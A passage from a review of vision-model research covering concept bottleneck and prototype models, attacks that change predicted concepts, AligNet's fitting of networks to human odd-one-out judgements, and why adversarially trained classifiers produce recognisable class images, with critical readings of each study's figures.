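Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM. It represents each state of a concept by a fixed list of numbers $\bar c$ plus an image-dependent list $r(x)$, and reduces the second when the network is unsure about the concept:

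$$\bar c + \big(1 - H(\hat p)\big)\,r(x)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of the concept, and $H$ measures its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\hat p$ is 0.5, $H$ is 1 and the image-dependent part disappears. If $\hat p$ is 0.99, about 92% of it remains.

This made corrections much more useful on noisy images. In a task with 50 kinds of animal and only a tenth of the available concepts, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate after corrections than the concept embedding model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report similar improvements for blur, reduced resolution and geometric distortion, and for models trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits in real-world photographs.

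Without corrections, specks on 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% on the bird task with a quarter of the concepts, and the concept embedding model's from 74.4% to 24.1%. Predicting named concepts evidently did not protect either model from a disturbance that people can easily ignore. MixCEM's protection also depends on the network being uncertain about unfamiliar images, so an attacker could try to bypass it by pushing the concept probabilities towards 0 or 1.

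### Attacks that change the concepts but not the label

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks meant to change a model's predicted concepts while keeping the label the same, whereas most adversarial attacks are meant to change the label. In one example, the model gives a knee X-ray the same arthritis grade as before the attack but now predicts a bone spur that isn't there, which could lead a doctor to recommend unnecessary treatment.

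The listed concepts can change without changing the label, even though the label depends on the concepts. A model lists a concept as present if its score is at least 0.5, so an attack that lowers a score from 0.55 to 0.45 removes the concept from the list but barely affects the weighted sum. With 112 concepts, the others can easily outweigh one whose score has changed a lot. The attack on the prototype digit classifier by Zheng and colleagues used a similar gap between a decision and its explanation.

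Sinha and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of three collections, leaving out images with a wrong label or many wrong concepts. The first attack tried to erase each concept that the model had found, and the table gives the percentage erased. On the X-rays, where concepts are graded, a concept counted as erased if its value changed by more than a fixed amount. "Hybrid" training teaches the concept part alone for the first half, then both parts together. The adversarial versions also learn from images attacked to cause concept errors.

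| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, adversarial | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, adversarial | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Joint training was the most vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it ties each concept score to the class as well as to the concept, which would be a form of leakage.

A second attack added concepts that the model had not found in the image. For the jointly trained bird model, it added 33% as many concepts as were originally present, and adversarial training reduced this to 13%. For hybrid training, the figure fell from 31% to either 23% or 7% (two tables in the paper give different values). A third attack erased and added concepts at once. The measure of its effect was the number of concepts common to the lists before and after the attack, divided by the number appearing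 in either, so a value of 1 means that nothing changed. For the jointly trained bird model, the attack lowered this value to 0.20 without adversarial training and to 0.49 with it.

Adversarial training therefore removed about half of the vulnerability on birds, but it made the models considerably less accurate. With joint training, species error rose from 19% to 27% and concept error from 13% to 19%.

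The size of the changes to the images is unclear. The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but the stated budgets are 0.2 for birds, 10 for X-rays and 30 for digits, which cannot all be on that scale. If the bird budget is, it allows changes of up to 51 on the 0–255 pixel scale, more than six times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The erasure attack takes up to 1,000 steps of 0.0001, which add up to at most 0.1, so raising the budget above 0.2 should have had no effect. Yet the reported success on birds rose from 65% to 99% when the budget doubled to 0.4. The experiments show that attacks can alter concept predictions, but not that they can do so with changes too small to notice.

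The defended models may also be less robust than they appear. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, when it could step back and continue in another direction. On the X-rays, the third attack changed concept values by an average of 0.7 in the hybrid model and 0.0019 after adversarial training. This reduction of more than 300 times, with little loss of accuracy, is far larger than adversarial training normally achieves. It could mean that the attack had stopped working properly. Sinha and colleagues did not try an attack designed for the defended models.

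They also do not compare concept models with ordinary classifiers, so their results do not show whether a concept bottleneck makes the label itself harder to attack. There is little reason to expect that it does, because the part that predicts the concepts is an ordinary neural network with no limit on how much it magnifies small changes in the image.

### Giving each concept a set of pictures

The names in a concept bottleneck model don't show what the network counts as an example of each concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, tried to solve this by tying every concept to visual prototypes. A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a photograph of a face. An encoder turns each part into a list of numbers $z$, which the model compares with the list $e_j$ of every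 prototype $j$:

$$q_j = \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z, e_j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\text{sim}(z, e_k)\big)}$$

These shares add up to one. Each prototype has its own concept probabilities, and the part's probabilities are the average of these, weighted by the shares. If a patch of hair is 80% like a prototype with blond hair and 20% like one with brown hair, the probability of "blond" is about 0.8. The model rounds this to yes before predicting the class, so the last stage cannot use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9. This prevents the kind of leakage in the crow and raven example.

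The user can inspect a table with one row per prototype, showing its picture and its concepts. For a collection of computer-drawn objects, one row shows a small sphere beside the words "small, cyan, sphere, metal". The table also shows how the model defines each concept. For example, the model counts something as blue if it looks like one of the prototypes marked "blue".

Two training steps keep each prototype consistent with its picture. The model repeatedly draws each prototype as an image and encodes that image again, so the prototype cannot contain information missing from its picture. Halfway through training, the model replaces every drawn prototype with the most similar part of a real training image.

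The table compares the result with a standard concept bottleneck model. All figures are percentages, and concept accuracy gives equal weight to present and absent concepts.

| Images | Concept accuracy, standard | Concept accuracy, with prototypes | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
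| Birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

Prototypes reduced accuracy little or not at all in these tests, and they allow more lasting corrections. Editing a prototype affects every future image, whereas a correction in a standard concept model affects only one. Colamonaco and colleagues tested such edits by deliberately mislabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the digit training data. Some prototypes then had the wrong concept, such as a picture of one digit labelled as another. Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

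The digit model had 30 prototypes, and digits are an easy case because anyone can see that a 4 is not an 8. The face model had 120 prototypes for concepts that include "pointy nose", and people may disagree about whether a picture shows one. Colamonaco and colleagues show example rows in which the concepts are easy to recognise, but they did not test how well users find mistakes.

The bird model also lacks much of the method's appeal. It treats the whole photograph as one part and uses features from a separately trained network instead of pixels. A user can look up the photograph behind a prototype, but the features may reflect details a person would not notice, as ProtoPNet's did with compression traces. Even in the other models, as in earlier deep prototype networks, users cannot see why the encoder represents a new image as similar to a prototype.

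Masking the rest of the image guarantees that other regions cannot directly influence a part's concepts. ProtoPNet's rectangles provide no such guarantee, because they could leave out pixels that affected the match. However, the segmentation network takes the whole image as input, so a change elsewhere could still alter the part's predicted boundaries.

Colamonaco and colleagues report no tests on shifted images or against adversarial attacks. An adaptive attack would be easy to design. It would move a part's features towards a prototype with the wrong concepts, much as Tramèr and colleagues moved images towards the wrong class centre.

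### Covering the most important part

PCMNet, introduced in *Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), finds concepts without concept labels. It is designed to find regions of any shape, such as a car's lights or grille, by dividing each location in the image among a small number of parts. It then groups each part's features within each class, and the centre of each group becomes a concept. One group might contain square headlights. To classify a new image, the model measures how similar the image's parts are to these centres and takes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class.

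People have to name PCMNet's concepts afterwards, so it is closer to ProtoPNet than to the models of Koh and colleagues. It isn't a strict bottleneck either, because its last layer also receives features from outside the parts, which no concept describes.

PCMNet labelled 90.2% of cars and 85.1% of birds correctly, compared with 84.5% and 81.5% for ProtoPNet and 86.5% and 82.0% for PIPNet. The car model used 3,092 concepts, far too many for a user to inspect. Merging similar ones reduced the number to 454, but accuracy fell to 74.7%.

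To test robustness, Alehdaghi and colleagues located the concept that responded most strongly in each image and covered a rectangle around its centre, taking up 10%, 20% or 30% of the image. They report that PCMNet's accuracy fell more slowly than ProtoPNet's and PIPNet's, with an advantage of 7.2 points when 30% was covered. They attribute this to PCMNet's wider range of concepts, which lets it use other parts of the object when one is hidden.

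The advantage is smaller than it sounds, because PCMNet was already three to six points more accurate on uncovered images. The test also covered a different part of the image for each model, wherever its strongest concept was, so some models may have lost more information than others. The comparison did not include an ordinary classifier, which might have done just as well.

Another of their results fits poorly with the explanation. When they deleted the most important concept from PCMNet's calculation without changing the image, PCMNet's score fell by 59 points on cars, compared with 9 for ProtoPNet. They count this as a strength because it shows that the displayed concept affects the decision. But if deleting one concept lowers the score that much, the model doesn't seem to spread its evidence widely. Covering part of an image may do less damage because a similar concept can respond to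 what remains visible.

Covering part of an image is a form of distribution shift, and Alehdaghi and colleagues do not report testing PCMNet against an adversarial attack. An adaptive attack could push the features of all the parts towards the concepts of a wrong class. It could also change the prediction through the features outside the parts, leaving the displayed concepts almost unchanged.

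## AligNet: fitting vision models to human similarity judgements

Concept bottleneck models depend on people naming the relevant concepts in advance. But people can also show how they group things without naming anything, for example by choosing the odd one out of three pictures. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used millions of such choices to retrain existing networks. Their method, AligNet, made the networks' similarity judgements much more like people's. Comparing the same network before and after retraining can therefore show how a better match with human concepts affects robustness.

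### A teacher fitted to odd-one-out choices

Choosing the odd one out of three pictures shows which two a person finds most alike. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they respond more to background colour and texture.

To get a network's answer, researchers compute the features of all three pictures and score the similarity of each pair by the dot product of their features. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, defined a network's *odd-one-out accuracy* as the share of triplets on which its choice matches a person's. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

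The human choices came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people. People often disagree, so even a perfect model of human similarity could match only about 66.7% of these answers. But THINGS has only one photograph for each of its 1,854 kinds of object. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint that retraining networks directly on these photographs nearly always made them worse at learning new classes from one example.

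AligNet avoids this problem in three steps. The first step builds a *teacher* from SigLIP-So400m, a large network that learned to match pictures with their captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues left its weights unchanged and learned only a simple transformation of its features:

$$x' = Wx + b$$

They fitted $W$ and $b$ to estimates of how people would divide their votes among the three pictures, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. A penalty kept $W$ close to a plain rescaling, which preserves most of the network's existing information about fine differences. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

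In the second step, the teacher labelled ten million triplets from about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the photographs into clusters by the teacher's features and built each triplet from two pictures in one cluster and one in another. Random triplets worked consistently worse, perhaps because three unrelated pictures often have no clear odd one out.

The third step retrains other networks, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's judgements. No person looked at these ten million triplets, so the students learn the teacher's predictions of human answers.

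### The loss for one triplet

For each triplet, the softmax function turns the three similarity scores into probabilities that each pair is the most similar. The student's loss compares its probabilities $q$ with the teacher's probabilities $p$:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{3} p_{tj}\ln\frac{p_{tj}}{q_{tj}} + \lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

$B$ is the number of triplets in a training batch, $t$ stands for one triplet and $j$ for one of its three pairs. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the student's weights $\theta$ for moving far from their original values $\theta_0$.

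The following table uses invented probabilities for the fox, starfish and cat.

| Pair | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Fox and starfish | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Cat and starfish | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Before training, the student treats the fox and starfish as most alike, so it picks the cat as the odd one out. Its loss on this triplet, ignoring the last term, is

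$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.25} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.65} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.99$$

After training, the student picks the starfish and the loss is about 0.04. The loss reaches zero only when all three of the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so a student that gives the right answer a probability of 1 still has a small loss if the teacher gives it less.

This loss uses no class labels or class centres, but it changes how classes are arranged in feature space. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that pictures from the same narrow category, such as two golden retrievers, moved closer together relative to other pairs, while pictures from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, moved apart. In one ordinary classifier, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, but moved towards other animals. AligNet therefore makes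 classes relatively more compact and their arrangement more human-like, and either change could explain a benefit.

The loss compares only unaltered photographs, so Alqithami's argument about narrow spikes applies here too. Even perfect agreement with the teacher would not guarantee any adversarial robustness.

### Agreement with people

To test the students on new judgements, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. Each triplet showed three pictures from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another.

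The supplement to the preprint also reports a control in which the students learned from the same teacher, but without fitting it to human choices. This control is essential because any network may improve by copying a stronger one, so only a comparison of the two teachers shows what the human judgements added. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy in percent. ViT-B learned from ImageNet labels, the two DINO networks from pictures alone, and SigLIP from pictures with captions.

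| Student | Different kinds: original | Different kinds: unfitted teacher | Different kinds: AligNet | One category: original | One category: unfitted teacher | One category: AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 62.2 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 60.9 |

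When objects came from different categories, ViT-B's agreement with human judgements started barely above chance. Copying a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements raised it by about 20 points, and fitting the teacher added another 12. For DINOv2, copying the unfitted teacher reduced agreement, so the whole improvement came from the human judgements. Gains within a single category were smaller, and DINOv1 did not improve at all.

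The AligNet students beat the human score of 61.9% on triplets of different kinds. The human score is how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four who saw the triplet, while the networks' score is how often they agreed with the majority of all five. A network that has learned the common view can therefore score well without judging similarity better than people do.

After training, the students also tended to be uncertain about the same triplets as people. Across different kinds of triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

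In another test, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two versions of a ViT-B, one trained with each teacher. They found 200 pairs of pictures on which the versions disagreed most and asked 49 people how similar the pictures in each pair were in content. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version and −0.12 with the other. The researchers had told people to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured AligNet because the other version seemed to rely more on colour and style. The result shows that AligNet captures similarity of meaning, which is only one way people find pictures alike.

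Odd-one-out accuracy is also a poor test of typicality, the property that Rosch studied. A network can correctly pick the truck as the odd one out from a robin, a penguin and a truck, even if it ranks the penguin as a more typical bird than the robin. *What is the doggest dog?* examines typicality by comparing the typical members of classes for people and for 42 networks.

### Learning from one example

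A network with a good feature space should need few examples to learn a new class. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features, using one labelled picture per class. They used ten datasets, including birds, flowers and scenes. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a dataset of pet breeds, it made DINOv2 2.7 times as accurate.

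Most of that benefit did not come from the human judgements. In the control experiment, students of the unfitted teacher improved nearly as much, and Muttenthaler and colleagues write that the gains are "in large part due to the teacher model and our distillation method". The fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. Comparing each network before and after AligNet therefore greatly overstates how much the human judgements contribute to this kind of learning.

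Training on human-like similarity did not replace ordinary training, either. A ViT-B trained from random weights on only the AligNet triplets reached about 27% accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class. A SigLIP network of the same size reached 56% when it had its usual training before learning from the triplets.

### Unfamiliar images, but no attacks

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured robustness to distribution shift with four tests called BREEDS. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every network on all four tests, and the weakest networks gained most.

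This is what we would expect if AligNet groups pictures by broad category, but it may not carry over to kinds of animal the students have never seen. The BREEDS pictures and the AligNet triplets both come from ImageNet, so the students had already learned where poodles belong before the final classifier saw only other breeds. The control with the unfitted teacher also tested learning from one example but not BREEDS, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from human judgements. Even the teacher network improved when Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained it on the triplets, which they see as a hint that human judgements account for a large share.

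They also tested several alternative versions of the ImageNet test set. The average gains over all networks were:

- 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs that networks tend to misclassify.
- 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs.
- 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

SigLIP networks became slightly worse on the last two. The newer SigLIP2 barely improved on these test sets or even lost accuracy, so the method may help networks less when they are already strong.

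Muttenthaler and colleagues compare these results with published figures for adversarial training and conclude that the two methods improve robustness about equally. On ImageNet-A, a ViT-B with AligNet reached 15.2%, and an adversarially trained one reached 8.8%. On ImageNet-R, the adversarially trained model did better, with 50.7% against 40.2% for AligNet. Their figures for ImageNet-C are 72.3% with AligNet and 34.3% with ordinary training, a gap far too large to be consistent with an average gain of 1.8 points. The two figures probably come from different scoring methods.

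The comparison also omits robustness to adversarial attacks, which adversarial training is designed to improve. Muttenthaler and colleagues report no test with PGD, AutoAttack or any other attack that has a perturbation budget, so AligNet's adversarial robustness is unknown. They describe the images in ImageNet-A as adversarial, but these are unaltered photographs, not images optimised against the network being tested.

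AligNet may well give little protection against ordinary pixel attacks, since the perceptual distance in Voráček and Hein's classifier gave almost none. However, AligNet trains on a different kind of human similarity, so its results could differ.

### Which kind of similarity helps?

AligNet focuses on what pictures show, but people also notice where the subject is, how the scene is laid out and where the camera was. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, trained networks on human judgements that reflect these properties.

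Sundaram and colleagues found that this improved on the original networks in many tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) lists counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, and dividing a picture into its parts. These tasks depend on layout and visual detail, so it makes sense that judgements about both would help.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well models agreed with people on small, distorted patches of images, retraining with AligNet changed agreement by less than two percentage points on every kind of distortion. "Human alignment" therefore covers at least two properties, and improving one may barely change the other.

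### Comparing hundreds of networks

Another way to study alignment is to check whether existing networks that are more human-like also perform better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) did this in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, using 491 networks trained on ImageNet and over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people.

They started from a theory of communication. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the cat than to the truck". If the two disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, each one carries at most this many bits of useful information:

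$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With 10% disagreement, $C$ is about 0.53. With 50% disagreement it is zero, because the student can do no better than guess. With 90% disagreement it is about 0.53 again, because the student can reverse every message. The theory therefore predicts that both very high and very low alignment are better than medium alignment.

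The networks followed this pattern. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of groups of five networks, chosen by how strongly their similarity scores correlated with people's. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.

| Alignment with people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 59.9 | 61.6 | 48.1 |
| Five nearest the average | 10.3 | 39.2 | 26.9 |
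| Lowest five | 30.9 | 51.3 | 38.1 |

The theory is a doubtful explanation for the last row, though, because it requires the least aligned networks to reverse most human comparisons, which is a much stronger condition than weak agreement with people. The type of network may matter more. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that all the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. If a few strong families happen to have low alignment, they could produce the same pattern.

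The differences in the table also exaggerate the overall relationship, because they come from only 15 of the 491 networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far each network's alignment was from the average, in either direction. The correlation between this distance and accuracy on these three test sets was between 0.15 and 0.24, which explains at most about 6% of the variation in accuracy.

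They allowed for differences in ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but other factors could still explain the correlation between alignment and the ability to learn from few examples. They found that training on a larger version of ImageNet tended to raise both, as did learning from a teacher network, so the two could be correlated even if neither affects the other. AligNet's control experiment supports this explanation, since most of the improvement in learning from one example came from copying a strong teacher.

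Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe their most aligned networks as robust to "natural adversarial attacks", but the test was again ImageNet-A, which involves no attacker.

### Human-like networks under AutoAttack

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) did use real attacks, running AutoAttack on 118 networks and comparing the results with 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score. Brain-Score is a collection of tests that compare networks with brain recordings and human behaviour, along with engineering tests such as accuracy on distorted pictures.

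The attack budgets were 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, far below the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Hoak and colleagues chose them so that ordinary networks would keep some accuracy and differ from one another. The results therefore concern small differences in resistance to weak attacks.

Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the two larger ones. On many individual behavioural benchmarks, networks that behaved more like people tended to be less robust at those larger budgets.

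Hoak and colleagues also left out seven networks with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. Earlier work had reported that this design resists attacks, but Hoak and colleagues suggest that gradient masking may have inflated the reported robustness, as it did for the classifiers with distant class centres.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, asked the reverse question, whether robust networks classify pictures as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed. For example, one might confidently classify a picture as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

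Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. By comparison, the majority answer of other people predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' figures are low partly because of the test's design. The two classifiers being compared always give opposite answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four must be 50%. No classifier agreed with people much more often than the others, although the test allowed for this.

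A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people across the 17 classifiers.

That last result is only weak evidence that there is no relationship, because the study tested just 17 networks, all from near the top of a robustness leaderboard. It also included no ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had brought the networks closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments on digits and CIFAR-10 in which, when a robust classifier and an ordinary one disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Adversarial training can make learned features look more human-like, but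 robust classifiers still disagree with people about many pictures.

### Shape bias as a control case

Research on *shape bias* shows how easily a human-like property can get credit for an improvement that something else caused. Most people see a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as a cat, but many networks trained on ImageNet classify it as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) retrained networks on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, which kept the shapes but replaced the textures, so the networks had to rely on shape. The networks also became more resistant to many kinds of image corruption, which suggested that shape bias had made them robust.

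But repainting both makes texture useless as a clue and exposes the network to an enormous variety of surface patterns. Mummadi and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated these effects by training networks on different mixtures of natural photographs, repainted ones and pictures that emphasise edges. Networks needed training on repainted pictures to be highly resistant to corruption, but shape bias had no clear correlation with resistance. They concluded that the variety of styles had caused the improvement and that shape bias was a by-product.

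Shape bias looks more promising for robustness to attacks than to corruption in the study by Hoak and colleagues. Several of the benchmarks that best predicted accuracy under AutoAttack measure whether a network classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. (They describe this in their conclusion as a preference for texture over shape, the reverse of what those benchmarks measure.) Two other strong predictors compare networks with the brain's early responses to textures.

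This doesn't overturn Mummadi and colleagues' conclusion. Hoak and colleagues picked the strongest correlations from 106 benchmarks, and some would look strong by chance. They also compared already trained networks that differed in many ways, and did not train any to rely more on shape. They cite Subramanian and colleagues (2023), who trace both shape bias and adversarial robustness to the range of fine and coarse detail a network uses, which would be another common cause. A proper test would increase shape bias by several methods and run AutoAttack on each network.

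### Does alignment make features easier to understand?

Human-like similarity could make a network easier to interpret even if it does not stop attacks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a strong correlation between the interpretability of a network's features and its agreement with people on broad similarities of meaning, the kind that AligNet improves most. It finds no significant correlation between interpretability and focusing on the same parts of a picture as people do. However, the reported significance levels are consistent with a comparison of only about six networks, so the test could have missed a moderate correlation.

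Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) measured interpretability in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by showing people what a feature responds to and asking them to predict where it would respond in a new picture. People could predict the features of networks trained on class labels more easily than those of networks trained without labels or on very broad data. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests, however, the networks trained on labels agreed least with people about how similar different kinds of thing are, before AligNet training. The two studies may not have used the same networks, but together they suggest that a network can have features people understand and still group things quite differently from the way people do.

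## Adversarially trained classifiers and their recognisable class images

The researchers discussed so far started with prototypes or human concepts and hoped that robustness would follow. Conversely, a network trained to resist attacks could acquire human-like prototypes that nobody designed. To check whether this happens, researchers turn the network's class scores into pictures.

### Growing a picture from a class score

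A *class image* is a picture with the highest possible score for a class $c$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\, s_c(x)$$

To make a class image, a researcher starts from a plain grey image or random noise and runs a few hundred steps of PGD to raise the class score. Without a perturbation budget, the image can change enough to show what the score depends on.

The starting picture can affect the final class image. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) describes starting from random noise whose pixel averages and correlations match those of real images of the class. This noise already contains the class's typical colours and rough layout, so some of what people recognise in the final image may not come from the network.

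Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. When they plotted the gradient of the loss as a picture, it looked like noise for ordinary networks but showed edges and other features that people notice for adversarially trained ones. They then attacked test images with very large budgets, such as an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.7 on CIFAR-10, 15 times the one used in training. The attacked images for the ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the originals, but those for the adversarially trained network often looked like real members of another class.

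Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, describe experiments by Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in which raising a class score in an adversarially trained network produced pictures that "uncannily resemble" the class. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomized smoothing, so it isn't limited to adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, report that Engstrom and colleagues (2019) argued that one can approximately recover a training image from a robust network's features.

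The contrast is striking, but the evidence for it comes mostly from researchers looking at the pictures. They usually know which class each picture should show, which makes the class easier to see. It would be fairer to ask people to name the class without telling them what it should be. None of these studies measured whether the pictures show what people consider typical.

### Patterns that people overlook

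Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary training lets a network use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people don't recognise, and that adversarial training narrows the choice to more recognisable ones. *Non-robust features* are patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can easily reverse.

Tsipras and colleagues showed how such features can work in a simple model. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely on it.

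An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, and the classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same attack cannot reverse the strong feature, which remains correct 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this model, any classifier that misclassifies a share $\delta$ of clean examples has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. This trade-off is one possible reason why adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy.

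Reliance on weak features could also explain the noisy pictures. Raising the score of a classifier that relies on them means changing thousands of features slightly, which would look like noise, whereas a classifier that relies on the strong feature requires a substantial change to the image.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. An ordinary classifier trained on only the more strongly related pixels was robust without any attacked images in its training data. Adding the weakly related pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. This is good evidence for the explanation in a simple case, but a network that classifies photographs can combine pixels in far more complicated ways.

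It is less certain that robust features are also human-like. Tsipras and colleagues argue that a network that ignores small pixel changes will be closer to human vision, because people ignore them too. But this is only one shared property, and Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers can still disagree with people about many pictures.

### A smoother surface

Helland and VanHoudnos offer an explanation based on how steeply the loss changes around an image. If an attacker can change each colour value $x_i$ by at most $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is small, the worst loss is approximately

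$$L(x) + \epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The attacker moves each pixel value in whichever direction raises the loss, which adds a term that grows with the steepness of the loss. Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on steepness. The ordinary loss puts the class boundary in a useful position, and the penalty stops the scores from changing abruptly. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that the two together are enough to produce recognisable class images, because smoothly changing scores keep the search for a class image from getting stuck on patterns unlike any real image.

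This is compatible with the idea of non-robust features. In the example above, a classifier that averages the weak features would have to multiply their average by about 33 to give as clear a score as the strong feature. That would also multiply its total steepness by the same amount, so the penalty favours the strong feature.

To test their explanation, Helland and VanHoudnos trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and made class images from random noise, using 2,048 steps for each. One training method was *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first and does not protect against strong attacks.

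| Training | Class images, as the researchers judged them |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation | Some suggestive patterns, mostly unrecognisable |
| Penalty on steepness | Recognisable parts, such as tyres or a mast |
| Adversarial training, one-step or PGD | Recognisable objects |
| TRADES | Less recognisable than with the other adversarial training |
| TRADES with an extreme penalty | Not recognisable; the network labels everything "ship" |

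The results support the claim that smoothness helps but is not enough on its own. Of the useful networks, the one trained with TRADES was the most robust but did not produce the most recognisable class images, so recognisability did not simply rise with robustness.

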